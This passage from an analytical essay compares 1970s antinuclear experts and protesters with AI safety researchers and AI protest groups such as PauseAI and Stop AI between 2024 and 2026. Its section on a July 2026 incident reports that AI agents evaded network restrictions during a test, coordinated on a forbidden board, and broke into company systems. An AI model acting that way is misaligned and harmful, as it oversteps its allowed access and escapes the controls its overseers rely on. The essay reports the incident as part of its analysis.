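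It is less clear how much of the credibility came from UCS itself. John Gofman, who testified for Sam Lovejoy, was not a member, and most radiation specialists disagreed with him. Occupiers could still gain authority from such an expert because they were trying to persuade juries and neighbours, not a licensing board.

### What experiments have found since

Psychologists can test on a small scale how a radical group affects the standing of a moderate one, a comparison historians cannot make for the Clamshell Alliance in 1977. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was radical in some versions and not in others. When the other group used radical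 tactics such as destroying property, participants thought the moderate group less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

The result supports the contrast mechanism, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the participants read short descriptions of the two groups side by side, whereas few Americans in 1977, except perhaps in New England, would have thought of UCS and the Clamshell together. The Clamshell's tactics were also milder than the property destruction in the experiments. Feinberg and Willer had themselves reported earlier that extreme protests make people identify less with a movement, so a radical group may help a moderate one while hurting their shared cause.

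Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, tested the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent five days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its gantries. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people three days before the campaign and contacted them again from 14 November, when 1,415 replied. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

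That rise is weak evidence on its own, because the annual United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab therefore looked at individuals and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to have warmed more to Friends of the Earth. The link was small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007 for support and 0.004 for identification). Reading more climate news that fortnight might have raised both, with no flank effect involved. Social Change Lab replied that this should also have raised support for climate policies, and growing awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with more support for them. If anything, the relation was slightly negative, though not significantly so. The reply has some force, but reading the news can change people's views of an organisation without changing their views of climate policies.

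The protest won Friends of the Earth supporters but did not raise support for its policies, a difference that matters for UCS. The survey also contained hints of polarisation. Among people who already disliked the moderate group, those who had heard more about Just Stop Oil were more opposed to climate policy, but this pattern did not show up clearly in changes over the fortnight. Like the experiments, the questionnaire named both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast.

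Grandy and Hiatt's study of hydropower covered 778 licence applications. Regulators approved 88 per cent, and only 5 per cent, or about 40, were withdrawn or rejected. Newspapers reported protests against 16 per cent of the projects, and 12 per cent faced both protests and formal objections from activists. Grandy and Hiatt measured regulators' freedom with an index of state laws protecting private property, reasoning that more such laws leave officials less room to restrict an owner. Seabrook and Diablo Canyon are hard to place on that scale because a single federal agency licensed both. The study measured whether the company got its licence, so it shows when a combination of tactics blocked projects but cannot show whether officials took the moderates more seriously.

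The Simpson experiments, the British surveys and the hydropower study all used campaign groups or formal objectors as the moderates, and none tested an organisation of experts. The results could differ for experts, because people expect Friends of the Earth to take sides, while scientists are useful as witnesses only if people believe they would report evidence against their own case. An expert group might therefore lose more from being confused with activists, or it might be harder to confuse with them.

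### When scientists take sides

Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested whether scientists lose credibility when they become political. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to the endorsement of a particular policy. The scientist was about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he advocated building more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not change.

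Advocacy itself therefore did little harm, though supporting one unpopular policy did some. If the same held in the 1970s, UCS could have campaigned for a halt to licensing without losing the public's trust, and the physicists who signed Hans Bethe's statement in favour of nuclear power also risked losing it. But the comparison is limited, because the scientist was fictional, had no record for opponents to attack, and made only one statement, while UCS campaigned for ten years.

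Floyd Zhang's 2023 study found more damage. He told some of the roughly 4,000 Americans in the study that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines when offered them. Their trust in scientists generally also fell somewhat. Biden's supporters hardly changed their views. Nuclear power in 1977 was a less partisan issue than that election, which may be part of why UCS could criticise the AEC under a Republican president and the NRC under a Democratic one.

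Neither experiment showed scientists alongside other people who were breaking the law. An inexpensive way to test the Seabrook question directly would be to give all participants the same critical report by a group of scientists and tell half the participants that protesters with similar worries had occupied a building site.

### UCS in Washington now

The strongest claim that UCS has lost standing comes from The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and has campaigned for lighter regulation of it. Its essay *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism*, probably written in 2023, argues that Democrats in Congress no longer seem to take UCS or the Natural Resources Defense Council seriously on nuclear power. Its main evidence is that, more than halfway through the year, Democrats on the key committees had not called any witnesses from the national environmental groups. According to the essay,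 they preferred pro-nuclear organisations such as the Clean Air Task Force to Ed Lyman, the physicist who speaks for UCS on reactors, and Lyman was "reduced" to writing an opinion article for *The Hill*, a newspaper that covers Congress.

Half a year of witness lists is weak evidence of a collapse, and Republicans controlled the House in 2023, so Democrats there could usually pick only one witness for a hearing. Senate votes are better evidence that a group that thinks regulation too lax had few allies in either party. The Senate had just voted 96 to 3 for an amendment to fund nuclear fuel production, which the Natural Resources Defense Council opposed, and it passed the ADVANCE Act almost as easily the following year.

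The essay also describes Lyman as having been a staple Democratic witness "for decades". If an opponent of UCS remembers it that way, the occupations of the 1970s cannot have done the group's reputation in Congress much lasting harm. The essay explains the recent decline only with recent developments, including the need to cut carbon emissions, the energy shortages after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the complacency of a movement used to winning.

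UCS now wants to keep old reactors running for the climate's sake, but it also wants stricter rules for new ones. Bailey (2018), in *Union of Concerned Scientists For Nukes!*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, wrote that the group had finally recognised that it could not meet its climate goals without nuclear power. The headline was an exaggeration, since Lyman went on criticising the safety of new reactor designs. The group's position is not easy to place on either side, and it may win UCS less attention than it had as a plain critic.

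Public opinion has changed as well. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reported that 77 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 23 per cent opposed it. Among those with strong opinions, supporters outnumbered opponents by six to one. Ann Bisconti's firm specialises in polls on nuclear power, and her questions had no option for the undecided, whom some polls in 1979 put at a third of the public. *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* (Bisconti, 2023) reported an earlier poll in which people judged ten possible sources of information. They rated a safety engineer at a nearby plant and a government laboratory scientist developing new reactors among the most credible.

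Bisconti took this as advice for the industry, but it also fits how UCS became known, through evidence from laboratory scientists and recruits from the NRC and the industry. People who trust insiders may listen to one who has changed sides. UCS would need to recruit new insiders, because the next generation of reactors has hardly begun to operate.

The Breakthrough Institute expects groups in the antinuclear environmental movement to become louder and better organised as the new reactors get closer to opening. Its essay calls the movement a key constituency within the Democratic Party and cites an estimate that these groups have combined budgets of more than $2 billion a year.

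## AI safety researchers and AI protest groups, 2024 to 2026

AI protest groups are much smaller than the antinuclear movement was, but they have much closer ties to experts. The Clamshell Alliance brought about 20,000 people to Seabrook two years after its founding, while Britain's largest AI protest as of early 2026 peaked at about 300. UCS's leaders are not known to have commented publicly on the occupations, whereas well-known AI researchers have spoken at protests, and one testified for a woman who had blocked a company's door. If guilt by association harms expert critics, the effect should be easiest to see among AI researchers.

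### Where the groups draw the line

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which for some of them includes human extinction. Many work for the companies that build the systems, and until recently most sought influence there, in government or at think tanks. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes the groups that chose to campaign in public. (Transformer is a newsletter whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of AI safety work.)

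Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, an idea it took from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published that March. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the American branch, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, leads the British one. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

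Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on developing AI, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, buys advertising and lobbies instead of holding demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

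The Clamshell's members agreed from the start to break the trespass law and later split over whether to cut fences. The AI groups split over whether to trespass at all, before most people had heard of them. PauseAI therefore uses milder methods than the Clamshell did, although its demand is about as sweeping.

Stop AI has also heckled the experts. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker, who chaired the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and their movement funded much early AI safety research. That April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of AI's dangers. The Seabrook protesters, by contrast, gave the lawyers an ovation. Heckling may even protect the experts, since anyone who saw a protester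 shout at Bengio is unlikely to think the two are allies.

### A chained door, hunger strikes and a lockdown

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sat down in front of it. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), officers told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. Transformer reported three arrests, including Reichstadter's. That was too few to embarrass San Francisco as the Clamshell's mass arrests had embarrassed New Hampshire.

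In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi told Transformer that he had been to a short, small PauseAI protest and wanted something harder to ignore. He thought the way to pressure a company was to come every day and be "actually annoying". A hunger strike is legal, so the tactic falls somewhere between PauseAI's rallies and Stop AI's blockades.

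In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man linked to Stop AI. The group alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies that he might attack OpenAI's staff. Unlike the talk of violence at the Clamshell, which had come from a hostile governor, this warning came from the group itself.

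PauseAI's American branch responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding. But Transformer reports that PauseAI organised a protest in 2024 together with the man Stop AI accused. Both statements can be true if the protest came before Stop AI was founded. The movement is so small, though, that a journalist can link almost any two groups, regardless of their rules.

### Marches, an attack and a jail sentence

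In late February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates the crowd at 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Pull the Plug's founders, one of whom had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. Marchers brought up extinction, artists' livelihoods, and the water and land that data centres use.

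In March, Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco that began outside Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk longer than almost anyone. For decades MIRI had regarded persuading the public as a distraction.

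Early on 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. AI safety researchers also condemned the attack, but many people on Instagram and Reddit cheered it. Social media comments are a poor sample of opinion, but they suggest that outrage at the attack was less widespread than the researchers might have expected.

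In June 2026 a jury heard the case over the February 2025 blockade and convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties and one of Stop AI's organisers, of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one of them, interference with a business, on what her lawyer called First Amendment grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's offices. She reported to jail in August, and her supporters called her the first person jailed over a protest against AI.

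Like the protesters at Diablo Canyon, Kaufmyn argued that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known academic critics of the AI industry, testified as her expert witness. Kaufmyn was surprised that the jury rejected her argument after hearing his testimony. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, who thought she might become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

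Russell testified for Kaufmyn, as John Gofman had for Sam Lovejoy. Russell had more standing in his field to lose than Gofman did, but there is no sign yet that he has lost any. In the remarks CBS News reported, the district attorney condemned protesters who endanger the public but did not attack the experts who backed them.

By the autumn larger organisations had joined in. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call to action for 20 October, lists National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded, among its partners. Krueger's new campaign group, Evitable, and Trazzi's Stop the AI Race were also listed, but PauseAI and Stop AI were not. Activists rallied outside OpenAI that day, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). According to an AFP report in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, Trazzi brought about 150 people back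 to OpenAI on 14 November for one of the rallies he had announced in about 20 cities. The protesters wanted the American and Chinese presidents, who were about to meet, to negotiate a treaty banning AI more capable than humans.

### Whether to keep the researchers apart

*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the bluntest case for separation. It argues that people distrust activists because activists seem to care more about their cause than about the truth. The essay concedes that PauseAI doesn't behave like that, but claims that it looks like groups that do, so spending money on it reduces public trust in AI safety arguments. The essay states this guilt by association as fact without measuring it, and one reader answered that the claim would be "huge if true".

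Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, gives a more practical reason in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Nobody knows yet which AI rules will prove useful, because the technology and the points at which a government could control it keep changing. A useful movement would have to revise its demands repeatedly, which crowds are bad at. Leicht also told Transformer that the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears a badly run popular movement could ruin both and expose sensible organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

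The Clamshell's slow consensus process illustrates the rigidity that worries Leicht, but it did not restrict UCS, which took up new subjects as the evidence changed. Leicht's argument is stronger against experts who turn their own organisations into a mass movement than against a mass movement that other people run.

Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view was a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass something on AI, and that whichever constituencies take part will shape it. He would start with jobs, surveillance and children. Leicht replies that extinction would be the first issue to drop off such a list.

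Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control dangerous AI systems, worries about how campaigning affects campaigners. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he sorts people by their demands. He classes groups such as PauseAI and MIRI as radicals because they want costly restrictions on AI development. He considers himself a moderate because he looks for cheap precautions that companies could take and tries to get them to spend a little more.

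Shlegeris argues that radicals are under less pressure to be accurate than moderates because of the audiences they address. He spends his time with company staff who know the subject, notice when he bluffs and sometimes change his mind. Radicals, he says, mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and whose attention they first have to win. He accepts that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and he does not claim that better habits of thought make the moderates' strategy right.

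Nuclear history supports his claim about audiences but not the way he matches audiences with demands. The Clamshell's pamphlets, written for the public, were less careful than UCS's testimony. But Ford and Kendall made as radical a demand as anyone at the cooling hearing, and they had to defend it before hostile experts. Critics can combine a radical demand with careful evidence if something forces them to defend both.

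Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to build MIRI, replied that wanting to seem moderate also distorts judgement. He pointed to forecasts from around 2021 that put human-level AI in about 2050 and the risk of disaster at about 5 per cent, and argued that the forecasters had picked figures that sounded reasonable. Another reader objected that he had confused moderate beliefs with moderate methods. Yudkowsky also accepted a correction about what one of the reports had said, which lent some support to Shlegeris's case for informed audiences.

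A former machine-learning developer who volunteers for PauseAI replied that thoughtful activists did follow the details, citing a campaign over specific safety-testing promises that Google DeepMind had broken. He admitted that real two-way conversation with company staff had become hard to get. He also thought that a radical flank prepares an audience for moderate persuasion, so the two approaches could work as a "pincer movement".

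Another forum writer thinks PauseAI's aims are mistaken but still wants a radical fringe to exist. He argued that officials will ignore peaceful critics if they can do so without consequences, but may compromise if refusing would drive people to join something worse. This is the bargaining mechanism, and his examples were Gandhi and Martin Luther King. He also wants the "sensible" side to keep its distance from the fringe. A reader pointed out that King had championed direct action, including sit-ins and marches that blocked streets. King, the supposed moderate, had therefore broken the law far more often than PauseAI has.

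Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help or hurt a movement. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as an example of one that helped. The public disliked the group and it declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a national issue, on which milder groups then won policy changes. A government could pay for insulation, but a pause in AI development is much harder to grant, so officials may have less to offer moderate AI groups.

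In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, radical tactics increased support for moderate groups, but radical demands did not. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI's demand for a pause does little for a researcher like Shlegeris. Only Stop AI's blockades could make him look moderate by comparison, and very few people have heard of them.

### Harrison's study of earlier protests

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for evidence that protest can restrain a technology. He chose cases that resembled AI either in who was developing the technology or in why people feared it, and estimated how much protest had raised the probability of an outcome in each. His estimates include 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, 20 to 40 for Reagan's turn towards a nuclear weapons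 freeze, and 10 to 30 for Germany's closure of its nuclear plants.

In Germany, the Greens grew out of the antinuclear movement of the 1970s, entered government in 1998 and agreed on a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed the phase-out. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, with mass protests under way and the Greens threatening her party in state elections, Merkel announced a moratorium, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Harrison takes this as evidence that public pressure can beat commercial and strategic interests, and that a public accident helps enormously. AI protesters have had no such party in government.

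His American case is much weaker. He counts the United States as a partial success because strict regulation "effectively blocks" new nuclear plants. But orders had collapsed mostly for other reasons, and Georgia has since opened two new reactors. He also writes that Italy never had nuclear power, but it built four plants and closed the last of them after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. He says he spent only a few hours on each case, so such mistakes are unsurprising. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests.

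His choice of cases is a bigger problem. He looked for cases where a technology had been restrained and protest might have mattered, so the sample cannot show how often protest fails. He also counted open letters and public advocacy as protest. That definition puts UCS's petitions and the Clamshell's occupations in the same category, so the study cannot show whether one helped the other.

Harrison offers two cases where experts and campaigners worked on the same problem. Scientists advising the American government pushed for a strong treaty against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while Friends of the Earth ran a consumer boycott. In Kazakhstan, arms-control specialists arranged American help to remove Soviet warheads after a mass movement had closed the nuclear test site. Harrison concludes that inside and outside strategies complement each other, which is plausible for the outcomes.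 It doesn't follow that the boycott made officials take the ozone scientists more seriously, and he notes that the chemical company DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes.

### A hearing, documents and witnesses

UCS became well known through a hearing that was held because a company needed a licence to run a reactor. An AI company needs no comparable licence to train a model, so critics have no such hearing to join.

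Governments have built partial substitutes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their most powerful models until President Trump rescinded it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

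Outside evaluators come closer to filling the role of Oak Ridge and the Idaho testing station. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited technical staff from the leading companies and tests those companies' models. It can find that a safeguard fails, but it cannot refuse a licence, and it holds no hearings where outsiders could question a company's engineers about the result.

The AEC would not let the intervenors compel witnesses in 1972, but a court can. In autumn 2025, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office went on stage at an event to serve Altman with a subpoena for a trial of Stop AI protesters. The jury in such a trial, however, decides whether the defendants blocked a door. A ruling on whether OpenAI's safety tests are adequate would need a different kind of case.

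There are more dissenting insiders at AI companies than there were at the AEC. According to NDTV, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter by August 2026 warning that AI could advance faster than their ability to understand or control it. They signed it themselves, whereas P. L. Rittenhouse read out his colleagues' names at the cooling hearing.

UCS's insiders were more useful in one respect, because they testified about particular numbers, such as the temperature limit for the cladding. A warning about the whole field gives a regulator much less to act on. The nearest AI equivalent would be an engineer who could use a company's own test results to show that a named safeguard does not work as claimed. PauseAI's campaign over DeepMind's broken promises was a step in this direction, since it held the company to what it had written.

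Shlegeris works in nearly the opposite way to UCS. He considers it an advantage that he can say most of his blunter things privately to the people who need to hear them. At Oak Ridge, William Cottrell's private letter to AEC headquarters had little visible effect until the intervenors produced it at the hearing. Many people in AI are in Cottrell's position, but so far no procedure makes their letters public.

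### Sites, neighbours and bills

The Clamshell Alliance could occupy the Seabrook site because a reactor has to be built in a particular place. Blocking OpenAI's front door on a Saturday did not interrupt model training, because the computers were elsewhere. Kaufmyn now wants Stop AI to turn to San Francisco's City Hall because, she says, it is legislators who have to stop the companies. But no rule gives San Francisco's supervisors the power over an AI model that Suffolk County had over the Shoreham reactor.

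A data centre, a warehouse of computers where companies train and run their models, is more like a reactor in that it takes up land and has neighbours. It also needs a great deal of electricity. Transformer cites a report by Data Center Watch that found a "sharp escalation" in local opposition in the second quarter of 2025. Local councils with a say over land use can cause problems for a data centre's owner.

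People who live near data centres and AI safety researchers often worry about different things. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that the two sides cannot agree on how much water data centres use, and he expects an alliance to fill up with bad arguments. The Clamshell Alliance also brought together people with different worries, including clam diggers and people who feared a meltdown, but it held together because stopping one plant would have satisfied both. Driving away a data centre can satisfy a town without resolving the researchers' worries, because the company can build in the next county.

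Electricity customers are the least certain part of the comparison. New Hampshire hurt Seabrook's owner most by forbidding it to charge households for an unfinished plant. AI companies raise money from investors and customers who can leave, and no state commission sets their prices. But the utilities that supply data centres have captive customers, and state regulators decide who pays for new power lines and generators. If household bills rise, AI could become an election issue much as Seabrook did in 1978, whatever voters think about the risk of human extinction.

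### An accident nobody had to flee

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got round network restrictions during a test and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

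An outside group could therefore publish an account within weeks, whereas engineers did not see inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island for years. But the protests that followed were small. Hundreds of people marched in London in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, about as many as in February. San Francisco's crowd of 150 was within the range of estimates for March. By contrast, more than 50,000 people rallied in Washington about five weeks after Three Mile Island.

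The organisers' skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Three Mile Island accident drove people from their homes, while the agents' break-in didn't force anyone to do anything. The antinuclear movement also already had local alliances in 1979. If an AI accident makes people fear for their physical safety, PauseAI's local branches may matter more than one would expect from their present size.

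### Executives who agree with the critics

UCS gained credibility by showing that the AEC's Milton Shaw could not defend his claim that the cooling criteria were adequate. AI researchers do not need to expose a similar denial, because OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of dangerous AI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement on AI risk in May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

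This makes it easier to assert the danger but harder to show that the researchers are independent. Some of them work for AI companies, and the field shares donors, conferences and friends with the people who run those companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey of AI safety experts that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". UCS never had this problem, because its insiders, such as Robert Pollard, had left the NRC before they joined.

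The Clamshell Alliance needed the experts' evidence to persuade people that reactors were dangerous. Kaufmyn argues that AI executives know the danger and go ahead anyway, and she can quote them to support this. She therefore needed Russell less than Lovejoy needed Gofman, except in court.

The executives usually answer that a company that stopped alone would be overtaken. Stop the AI Race has built its demands around this objection. In March it asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did, and in November it asked the two governments to sign a treaty. In May, MIRI published a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear power offers little guidance here, because an American utility that cancelled a reactor lost money but did not give a lead to a rival utility or to China.

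Blockades also have different effects when the target employs moderates. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Public Service Company of New Hampshire sided with UCS, but some of the people behind OpenAI's chained door may have signed the researchers' letter. A blockade or a threat could make them less willing to talk to outside critics, and that contact matters far more to AI safety than similar contact did to UCS. The volunteer who found company staff hard to talk to may have noticed an early sign of this, though staff could have other reasons for avoiding PauseAI.

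### What people think of AI, and of the researchers

The public is wary of AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of British opinion, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with it, up from 62 per cent in 2023. In an NBC News poll in early 2026, American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Protest is unlikely to have caused much of this wariness, since British AI protests were still drawing a few dozen people in the summer of 2025.

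People who are wary of AI do not necessarily trust AI safety researchers. Extinction is the researchers' main worry, but in a 2025 poll by Seismic every demographic group ranked it last among its concerns about AI. UCS had an advantage because it worked on reactor accidents, which were also the public's chief fear.

It is just as hard to tell how the protests affected safety researchers' access to politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, after the blockade, the hunger strikes and the lockdown, so these had not made every politician unwilling to meet MIRI. But the visit doesn't show that Stop AI helped. Sanders has spent his career opposing billionaires, and Yudkowsky and Soares had a best-selling book out, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either would explain the visit.

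Social Change Lab surveyed the public before and after Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, and the same method would work for AI protests. The organisers of the October walkout announced its date weeks ahead, so pollsters had time to prepare a survey on trust in AI safety researchers. Separate questions about researchers employed by AI companies would be useful, because the public may trust them less than it trusts university professors, and a protest outside their employer's offices could affect trust in the two groups differently.
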